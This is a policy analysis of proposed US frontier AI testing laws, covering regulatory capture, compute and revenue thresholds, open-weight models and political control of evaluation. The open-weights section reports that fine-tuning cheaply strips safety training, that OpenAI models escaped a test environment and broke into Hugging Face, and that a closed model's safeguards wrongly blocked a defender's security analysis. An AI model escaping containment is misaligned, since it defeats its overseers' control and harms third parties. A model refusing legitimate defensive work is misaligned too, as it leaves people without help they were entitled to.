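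A more plausible version of the charge is that large developers support laws that match what they already do and resist the rest. SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, fits this well. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators responded to opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the framework and reporting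 duties in the federal draft of June 2026 closely track the state laws.

A law like this costs established companies very little, because they already employ people who write the reports. A newcomer that crossed the law's threshold would have to hire such people. This gives the established companies an advantage, though probably a small one for laws about publishing documents.

The most prominent recent accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, and he returned to the subject a year later, when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published another appeal for legislation, which was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks objected the same day, calling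 the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He would rather leave the matter to product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic responds that its proposals exempt small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

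Money from large AI companies and their executives has also gone to both sides of the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). The opposing group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Its early backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The incumbents are therefore hard to describe as a united group seeking protection.

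None of this shows what any executive privately wants, and a legislator doesn't need to know. When OpenAI published its federal plan in June, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that most commentators asked why the company had written it. The Institute went through the provisions instead. That seems more useful, since a bill's thresholds will have the same effect whatever the motives behind them.

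### Which companies each proposal covers

The proposals combine three measures of size: training compute, revenue and spending.

| Proposal and tier | Training compute | Revenue and spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | No test | All |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a published safety framework, registration and an annual compliance audit |
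| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also assessment by an IVO |
| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10^25 | In a year, AI revenue above $500 million or AI research and development spending above $1 billion | All |

S. 2938 has the simplest coverage rule and the strictest one for small companies. It applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system above its size threshold. A ten-person startup that heavily retrained such a model would have the same duties as the company that built it and face the same minimum fine. But the Energy Department would run the tests itself, and the bill charges developers no fee for them. The startup's burden would be the staff time spent answering requests and the delay to its product.

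The threshold in S. 2938 is also hard to change. The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The same threshold could easily stay in place for the program's seven years.

The FRONTIER Act applies its most expensive duty, the IVO assessment, only to its top tier, very large developers. A developer is in this tier if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, counting its affiliates, and it checks whether it qualifies at the start of every month. A developer that newly qualifies gets at least 90 days to retain an IVO.

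The middle tier includes smaller companies than one might expect from the figures. Fifty million dollars over three years is only about $17 million a year, so the spending test largely determines which companies are in the tier. A laboratory that has raised billions and sold very little would be included once it trained a large enough model. Spending is probably the better guide to what a laboratory can build, and a company that can spend $1 billion can afford an auditor.

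Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and may raise them but not lower them. The review must account for inflation and for improvements in chips and training methods. The ban on lowering the thresholds protects small firms from a regulator who wants to expand the program. It also means that if a cheaply trained model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring its developer under the law.

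Anthropic's framework sets the compute threshold ten times lower but applies only to developers that meet "both" criteria, size of model and size of business. Some press accounts said that either was enough, perhaps because a developer can meet the business test through either revenue or spending. Quartz (2026) described the combination correctly. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts only five companies that meet both: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It still describes the rules as a moat, because a latecomer would have to pay heavily to comply. But the rules would not apply to a latecomer until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research, and by then it should be able to afford compliance.

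### The draft bill that Sacks criticized

The leaked draft differs from the June framework on this point. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, that never mentions Anthropic. The company has since acknowledged the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

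According to Rijo, the draft defines a "frontier developer" as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of revenue or spending. The draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, which presumably applies to the upper tier. Rijo describes the safety plans, incident reports and paid outside evaluators as requirements for "the biggest AI labs," which suggests that the lower tier has lighter duties. So Anthropic dropped the revenue or spending condition from the basic definition but apparently kept a version of it for the expensive requirements.

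That makes Sacks partly right. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." His prediction could prove true of who would be called a frontier developer, but it is much less convincing about who would have to pay for evaluations.

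It might come true sooner than falling costs alone would suggest, because of how the draft counts compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). The definition leaves unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model, which took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, has itself "trained" a frontier model. Many startups adapt models they did not build, so the drafters should add a sentence to settle this.

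Sacks later objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, so rules meant for advanced systems would also cover less capable ones and favor better-funded laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The gap is real and is a good reason not to use 10^25 alone. But it is not an argument against the June framework, which would impose no obligations on a small company above the compute threshold.

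Safety advocates attacked the same draft for nearly opposite reasons. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft puts Anthropic's business interests first by being weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a license or set standards. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgment and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available."

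This is also a charge of capture, arguably a stronger one than Sacks's. As Hashim points out, the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic, which gives the company an obvious interest in a high bar for blocking models. But the remedies conflict. Cheap, undemanding audits are easy on startups but protect poorly against false assurance, while the licensed, intensive evaluation Hashim wants would cost more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Cimino responded mainly to the safety advocates' criticisms.

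### What a fixed testing cost does to a small budget

A rough calculation shows how much it matters where the compute threshold is set. A training run of *F* operations costs *F* × *p* / (3,600 × *r*) dollars, where *p* is the price of a chip-hour in dollars and *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its chips each achieved between 380 and 430 trillion operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14. The Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At those rates, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 costs about $139 million, and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion.

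Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At $2 an hour, that comes to $62 million. The formula gives $53 million, so the estimate is about right.

If an evaluation cost $5 million, it would add 36% to the computing cost of the 10^25 run, 3.6% to the 10^26 run and less than 0.4% to the 10^27 run. The $5 million is only an assumption, since no IVO exists yet to set a price. In its simplest form, the incumbent advantage is that the company at the frontier would pay a hundredth as much, relative to its training bill, as the company just over the lower threshold.

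These percentages overstate the burden in one way, because the final training run is only part of a model's cost, and salaries, data and failed experiments can easily exceed it. They understate the burden in other ways. A mandate may require a new assessment every six months, and the developer's own engineers have to prepare for each one. Delay can also do more harm than the fee, since a startup with one product earns nothing while it waits, whereas a large company can keep selling last year's model.

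Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed line reaches smaller companies every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has estimated that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by around 30% a year. If that continues, and the evaluation stays at $5 million:

| Years after the starting prices | Cost of 10^25 operations | Evaluation as a share | Cost of 10^26 operations | Evaluation as a share |
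|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | 36% | $139 million | 3.6% |
| 3 | $6.3 million | 79% | $63 million | 7.9% |
| 5 | $3.7 million | 134% | $37 million | 13% |
| 7 | $2.2 million | 226% | $22 million | 23% |

A company with a fixed budget of $30 million for a training run would start well below the threshold of 10^26 operations and cross it in a little under six years as computing prices fell. It would then be a covered developer under S. 2938, unless Congress had changed the definition. The starting prices are from 2024, so part of the price drop may already have happened.

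Earlier proposals show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that put any system trained with at least 10^24 operations in a "medium-concern" tier. Even then, Mowshowitz thought the threshold should be higher, as he wrote in *RTFB*. At the prices above, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, which many university departments could afford.

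SB 1047 partly solved this problem. According to the forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance clause would have covered more and more companies as training methods improved, although a developer could claim an exemption by certifying that its model could not cause massive harm. The final version dropped that clause and covered only models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the prices above, a training run at the 10^26 threshold would have cost less than $100 million after about fifteen months, so the law would no longer have covered it.

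A dollar condition automatically exempts small companies as costs fall, but dangerous abilities get cheaper too. The early performance clause burdened startups because it was based on what models could do. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its framework and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the compute figure. No proposal entirely avoids the trade-off between covering the companies that can afford testing and covering the models that most need it, and over time more of those models may come from companies that can't afford testing.

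### Evidence from European privacy law

No country has had a frontier testing mandate long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition. The most useful comparison is probably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and imposed compliance duties on companies of nearly every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites before and after that date, recording which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, each site used for EU visitors. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share among the vendors that remained. The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration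 had both faded in the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators scrutinized most closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger losses among phone apps. The study followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The study relies heavily on timing, so other changes in the store during those months could account for some of the fall.

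Together these results make the worry about small firms hard to dismiss, but the size of the effects does not carry over well to developers of the largest AI models. Many app developers are individuals or tiny companies for whom a few thousand dollars in legal fees can be decisive, while a developer training a model with close to 10^26 operations has already secured more than $100 million. The need for capital keeps most companies out of that market whatever the law requires. The GDPR also restricted what companies could do with personal data, which an evaluation mandate does not do, and those restrictions may have hurt advertising vendors more than the paperwork did.

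Small developers could lose customers to larger ones even if a law exempts them all. In the website study, websites choosing suppliers seem to have regarded large vendors as safer under the new rules. A hospital choosing between two AI models might likewise prefer the one with a report from a federally licensed assessor. An exempt startup would save $5 million but have no such report to show the hospital. Supporters of exemptions rarely discuss this disadvantage, which could matter more than the fee.

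### How much tiers and public money would help

Supporters reply that a well-drafted law removes most of the burden, and the figures support this. Under Anthropic's framework, the same $5 million evaluation would cost a covered developer less than 1% of its annual AI revenue or less than 0.5% of its annual research spending, depending on which test the company met. At the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, average spending is about $3.3 billion a year, so two assessments a year would cost about 0.3% of that. In the middle tier, a $5 million compliance audit would cost at most about 1.5% of average annual spending. The audit could equal 30% of revenue for a laboratory with very few sales, but such a laboratory already relies on investors to cover its expenses.

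Public or pooled funding, which Anthropic suggests mainly to keep evaluators independent, would reduce the burden further. If companies contributed to a common fund in proportion to their revenue, paying for evaluations would no longer be harder for small companies than for large ones. The Food and Drug Administration offers similar relief to small drug companies. It charged about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Neither this kind of funding nor a fee waiver covers the developer's own staff time or sales lost during a delay.

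A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes going further by basing coverage on the company instead of the model, for example on its total annual spending on AI research or computing. This would solve the problem of the fine-tuning startup, since a company with a small budget would be exempt no matter whose model it adapted. It would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

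Critics answer that legislators can lower a threshold once the program exists, and the record so far is mixed. California raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold during negotiations and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a large developer. In Congress, the threshold fell. The June 2026 discussion draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. A month later, the FRONTIER Act set the figure at $50 million over three years, although it added the $1 billion spending test, which exempts nearly all startups.

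Once a law is in force, the risk of expansion depends on who can change its thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can only raise them, and S. 2938 leaves the decision to Congress. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and doesn't rule out lowering the thresholds, so Sacks's fear of gradual expansion applies most directly to that proposal. The EU gives its regulator even more room. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can amend that figure without new legislation.

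Revenue tests can become outdated as well. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was founded in 2022 and announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. Fernandez found it hard to imagine a startup with even $500 million. Anysphere would still be covered only if it trained a model above the compute line. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million figure for inflation, which is sensible but far too slow for an industry in which a company can reach $1 billion in three years.

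Any sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French labor rules that begin when a firm has 50 employees, and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. AI developers are unlikely to turn away revenue to avoid a $5 million audit, but they might well stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, particularly under S. 2938, where crossing the threshold triggers every duty at once. The FRONTIER Act's lighter first tier gives them less reason to do so.

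For a bill that sets its threshold by compute alone, the most useful amendment is probably a spending test like the FRONTIER Act's, and a clear rule that a company is not responsible for the compute that went into a model it only adapted. Exempt developers should also be able to request an evaluation, at public expense or for a reduced fee, so that a startup can compete for the hospital's contract while it is still small.

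## Open-weight models under a testing mandate

When an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a closed model, the developer can retrain the model, tighten its filters or switch it off for every customer. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer loses most of these options once the model is published. The developer can remove its own download page, but the copies on other people's computers remain. It can't see how people use those copies or vouch for the versions they make.

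Testing laws depend heavily on the developer keeping control of the model, because corrective action and emergency orders assume that somebody can still change it. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organizations signed in July, is an open letter supporting open releases, but it accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

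### Which safeguards survive a release

Trained refusals are the only safeguard on a hosted model that is part of the weights. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave out the screening program. They also have no account for the developer to suspend.

The refusals are also easy to remove. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing nearly all of them from a Meta model with one graphics chip and less than $200. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models. It added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

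A tester should therefore give a planned open release little credit for its safeguards and measure what a skilled user could make the model do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried this by retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and added at most a little to what other open models could already do in biology. This is useful evidence, though someone may later find a better way to retrain the model.

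Mistakes also last longer with open-weight models. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability and someone discovers it three months after release. If the developer of a closed model fixes it at once, the public is exposed for three months. If people keep using copies of an open model for two years after release, the exposure is eight times as long. Defenses may improve, and thieves can steal closed models, but the same test still prevents more harm when the release is permanent.

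### What the two bills do about open releases

S. 2938 defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system." Publishing the weights of a large enough model would therefore be illegal unless the developer takes part in the Energy Department's testing program. The bill has no exemption for research or free releases. But it would let a participating developer publish the weights even after an alarming test result, and no later law could recall them.

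The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention open models by name, but its cybersecurity clause refers to "nonpublic" weights, which suggests the drafters had open models in mind. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. The act also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification," a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had sold access to a model and then published its weights would probably have to issue a new transparency report by the time of publication.

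The Under Secretary of Commerce can order an outside assessment from the largest developers after such a change, but it doesn't have to happen before release either. This gap is tolerable for a closed model, because a late assessor can still recommend a fix that reaches every user. With published weights, the fix would reach only people who chose to install the new version.

Emergency orders have a related weakness. Unless an order provides otherwise, it applies to any model made by modifying the restricted one, including by fine-tuning or merging. It also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act "in concert or participation" with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order probably doesn't meet that description.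 The order would stop the developer from distributing the model, while independent copies stayed in use.

Incident reporting is also harder for open models. A frontier developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The publisher of an open model may first learn of an incident from the news, whereas a company that hosts its model may find the evidence in its own logs.

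### A fine-tuned chemistry model

Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it on chemistry papers and publishes the result. The fine-tuning takes 10^22 operations, or 0.005% of the original training, and costs about $14,000 at the computing prices used earlier.

S. 2938 doesn't define "substantially modifies," so the laboratory can't be sure whether the bill covers it. If it does, the Energy Secretary may request the data used to train the system. The laboratory has its chemistry papers but not the original developer's data, and the bill makes no exception for material a developer doesn't have. A reasonable Secretary would ask for less, but few universities would risk a minimum fine of $1 million a day to use a free model.

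Like the leaked Anthropic draft, the FRONTIER Act adds fine-tuning compute to the original training compute, so the chemistry model is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the laboratory is a frontier developer, which the bill defines as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. A broad reading would count the combined total and include the laboratory, while a narrow one would count only the 10^22 operations the laboratory used itself and exclude it.

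| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, broad reading | FRONTIER Act, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the laboratory covered? | Yes, if its changes are substantial | Yes, in the lowest tier | No |
| Before or at publication | Take part in federal testing; supply requested material | Publish a transparency report | No duty |
| After publication | Keep supplying requested material | Report serious incidents | No duty |
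| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Could it receive its own emergency order? | The bill has no such orders | Yes | Probably not |

Even under the broad reading, the laboratory would have little work to do. Its transparency report would cover details such as the release date, supported languages, intended use and any restrictions. The report must also include risk assessments made under a developer's safety framework, but the laboratory would be too small to need a framework. A start-up with the same model and a small budget would have the same duties.

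The bill allows emergency orders only against frontier developers. Under the narrow reading, the government might therefore have no power under the bill to stop the laboratory from distributing the chemistry model, even if the model turned out to help people make nerve agents. Congress could address this by exempting small modifiers from routine duties while allowing emergency orders against anyone who distributes a restricted model.

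Other lawmakers have found workable limits for the routine duties. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the laboratory, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Neither rule would cover someone who spends $200 on removing refusals. But anybody with the weights can do that privately, so it is better to check the model at its original release.

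### How a mandate could discourage openness

A company that sells access to a model can pay for compliance out of its revenue, but a developer who gives a model away has no sales to weigh against a fine, so even a small legal risk may be enough to stop the release. In 2024 Meta declined to release its multimodal open models in the European Union, citing the unpredictability of regulation there. The case shows that legal risk can lead open developers to withhold models, but the dispute was mainly about data protection, and a testing law might not have the same effect.

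Both sides in the US debate seem to think uncertainty deters people. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* reports that when an OpenAI executive raised regulatory uncertainty in connection with Chinese open models, David Sacks replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable."

The most direct objection to testing itself comes from The Batch, the newsletter of the AI educator Andrew Ng. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) argues that required tests before release would slow US developers down and could help them "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture." It says a standard set of tests would be useful but should come from the market. Ng's letter the following month, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), adds that sudden restrictions on closed models push companies and governments toward open ones. He wrote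 it just after the US government restricted exports of two Claude models and Anthropic shut off one of them, Fable 5, for all users worldwide.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) makes the broader complaint that policymakers are focusing more on who may build, copy and distribute AI than on what it can do. The complaint applies better to a ban on open models than to a test of dangerous abilities, which is at least an attempt to find out what a model can do.

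Fewer open releases would also hurt research. When a model's weights are public, any university can do the white-box testing that outside auditors otherwise have to negotiate for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that open models can help researchers improve AI's safety and security (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Open-weight models can also help companies investigate attacks. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with a closed US model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less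 restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

Supporters of open-weight models also have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Its letter is also weaker evidence against testing than it may seem, because it opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions," not mandatory tests, and praises open weights for allowing rigorous evaluation.

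### The argument from Chinese open models

Critics warn that if a mandate discourages American open releases, users will turn to Chinese models, over which US law has limited reach. Masnick makes a version of this argument in a July 2026 Techdirt article, writing that restricting open models would guarantee an ecosystem "built on non-American tools."

The Chinese alternatives are good and widely used. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet. When Kimi K3 was released in July, it outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public text ranking and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license lets users modify and redistribute the model, although some businesses that sell access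 to it need a separate agreement.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Longpre and colleagues, found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than those from US companies. Another 2025 study examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. It found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly use over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Neither figure represents the whole market, because downloads include automated ones and OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models. Both studies also predate Kimi K3.

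China took the lead in open models while the US had no testing mandate, so a mandate can't explain that lead. A simpler explanation is that the leading American laboratories mostly kept their best models closed, while Chinese companies used open releases to win users. A badly drafted mandate could widen the gap, but repealing or rejecting one would not close it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another way Congress could respond, with legislation that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

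The critics have a stronger argument about enforcement. Both S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act can apply to a foreign developer whose model enters US commerce, but a fine may be hard to collect from a company in Beijing. Neither bill forbids an American business to download or host a model just because its developer ignored the law.

Just Security suggests requiring models from any country to pass a safety assessment before entering the US market. China already requires developers to submit models for screening, mostly of their content, before offering them to its public. A US rule could bind American cloud companies and large customers, who have reasons to obey, but it would do little to stop a criminal with a copy of the weights. In a July statement on open weights, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same point against banning Chinese models, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate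 US businesses." He concluded that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

A national mandate can't keep a dangerous ability from criminals once a comparable foreign model is public, but it can delay the ability's first release if an American developer reaches it first. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which criticizes the export order on the two Claude models, concedes that such a control can provide "friction and time."

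### The case for a check before release

Amodei wants mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed," and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Masnick isn't persuaded, partly because Anthropic has released no open-weight models. But the argument that releasing weights is irreversible doesn't depend on who makes it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. His example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down hosted models but exempts open weights because nobody can shut those down.

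Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the open-source database Redis and writes as antirez, accepts part of this argument. He thinks security matters most inside the laboratories, but he argues that no company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough, and he calls for an international safety body.

Supporters add that few open developers would be affected. Ripon Advance reported that Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies." Even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model falls well below the threshold in both bills. This is less reassuring for the chemistry laboratory than for a company that trains its own models, because the laboratory's status depends on compute that somebody else used.

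A public model is also easy to test, since testers need no permission and can retrain it as they like. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it. Such a quick assessment helps customers and defenders, but it came too late to prevent the model's release. Testing before release needs the developer's cooperation, just as it does for a closed model.

Kimi K3's release suggests a compromise in which a law could require developers above the threshold to host a model for a period, with proper access for testers, before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly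 adopted standards for deciding when to release advanced models openly, and similarly proposes releasing them in tiers according to demonstrated safety.

The FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes, because releasing a model's weights may already trigger a new risk assessment under it. Congress could require an outside evaluator to complete that assessment before the release, with a firm deadline so that a delayed test could not block the release indefinitely. Congress would also have to decide who can stop the release if the result is bad, because a warning alone would not prevent the release of a model that could not then be recalled.

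### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree mainly about added risk, the harm an open release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with closed models, other open models and the internet. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 measured part of this risk. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

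These results put Kimi K3 well behind the frontier, but UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the US models' safeguards. Attackers get the public versions of those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A more useful experiment would give people of equal skill either an open model they can alter freely or a closed model as its developer sells it. If the group with the closed model tried to jailbreak it and did about as well as the other group, an open release would add little risk. If the safeguards kept that group well below 17 steps, Kimi K3 would be more useful to attackers even though it is less capable.

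UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Critics of a mandate could argue that this lag gives defenders time to prepare. That claim could be tested by counting how many of the software flaws that closed models find are patched before an open model can exploit them.

In biology, a lead of a few months may be worth much less. Amodei fears that models could help people weaponize viruses quickly while defenses take years to build. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more optimistic, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and AI would probably make them slightly more effective before it made them vastly more so. Small attacks would then prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. Government action would help with the next release, but models already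 published would still be available. Controlled trials that measure how much an altered open model helps novices with laboratory work would provide better evidence than waiting for an attack.

Counts of real misuse incidents will be hard to interpret. A closed developer can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such logs for privately run copies of open models. If few attacks with open models are known, such attacks might be rare, or investigators might be unable to see them. Investigators would need to identify the model behind software recovered from attacks, and then compare the number of attacks with how widely people use each kind of model.

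## Political control over evaluation

Under several proposals, a political appointee would decide how to respond to tests of a model's abilities. Critics fear that, even if the tests are accurate, the appointee could favor friendly companies, punish unfriendly ones, or demand changes unrelated to safety.

Undefined criteria make political control easier, because an official who never has to state how much risk is too much can reach a different answer for each company. The danger grows if the official can overrule the testers. If the reasons are secret, outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports the decision or whether a rival's model would have failed too. The official can also use a power meant to prevent cyberattacks to pressure a developer over what its model says about politics, since a developer losing sales every day may agree to almost anything to end the delay.

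### The executive order and the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, although no federal law required anyone to test them. Relations between the company and the Trump administration were already bad. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from wide release.

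On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

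Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its deployment.

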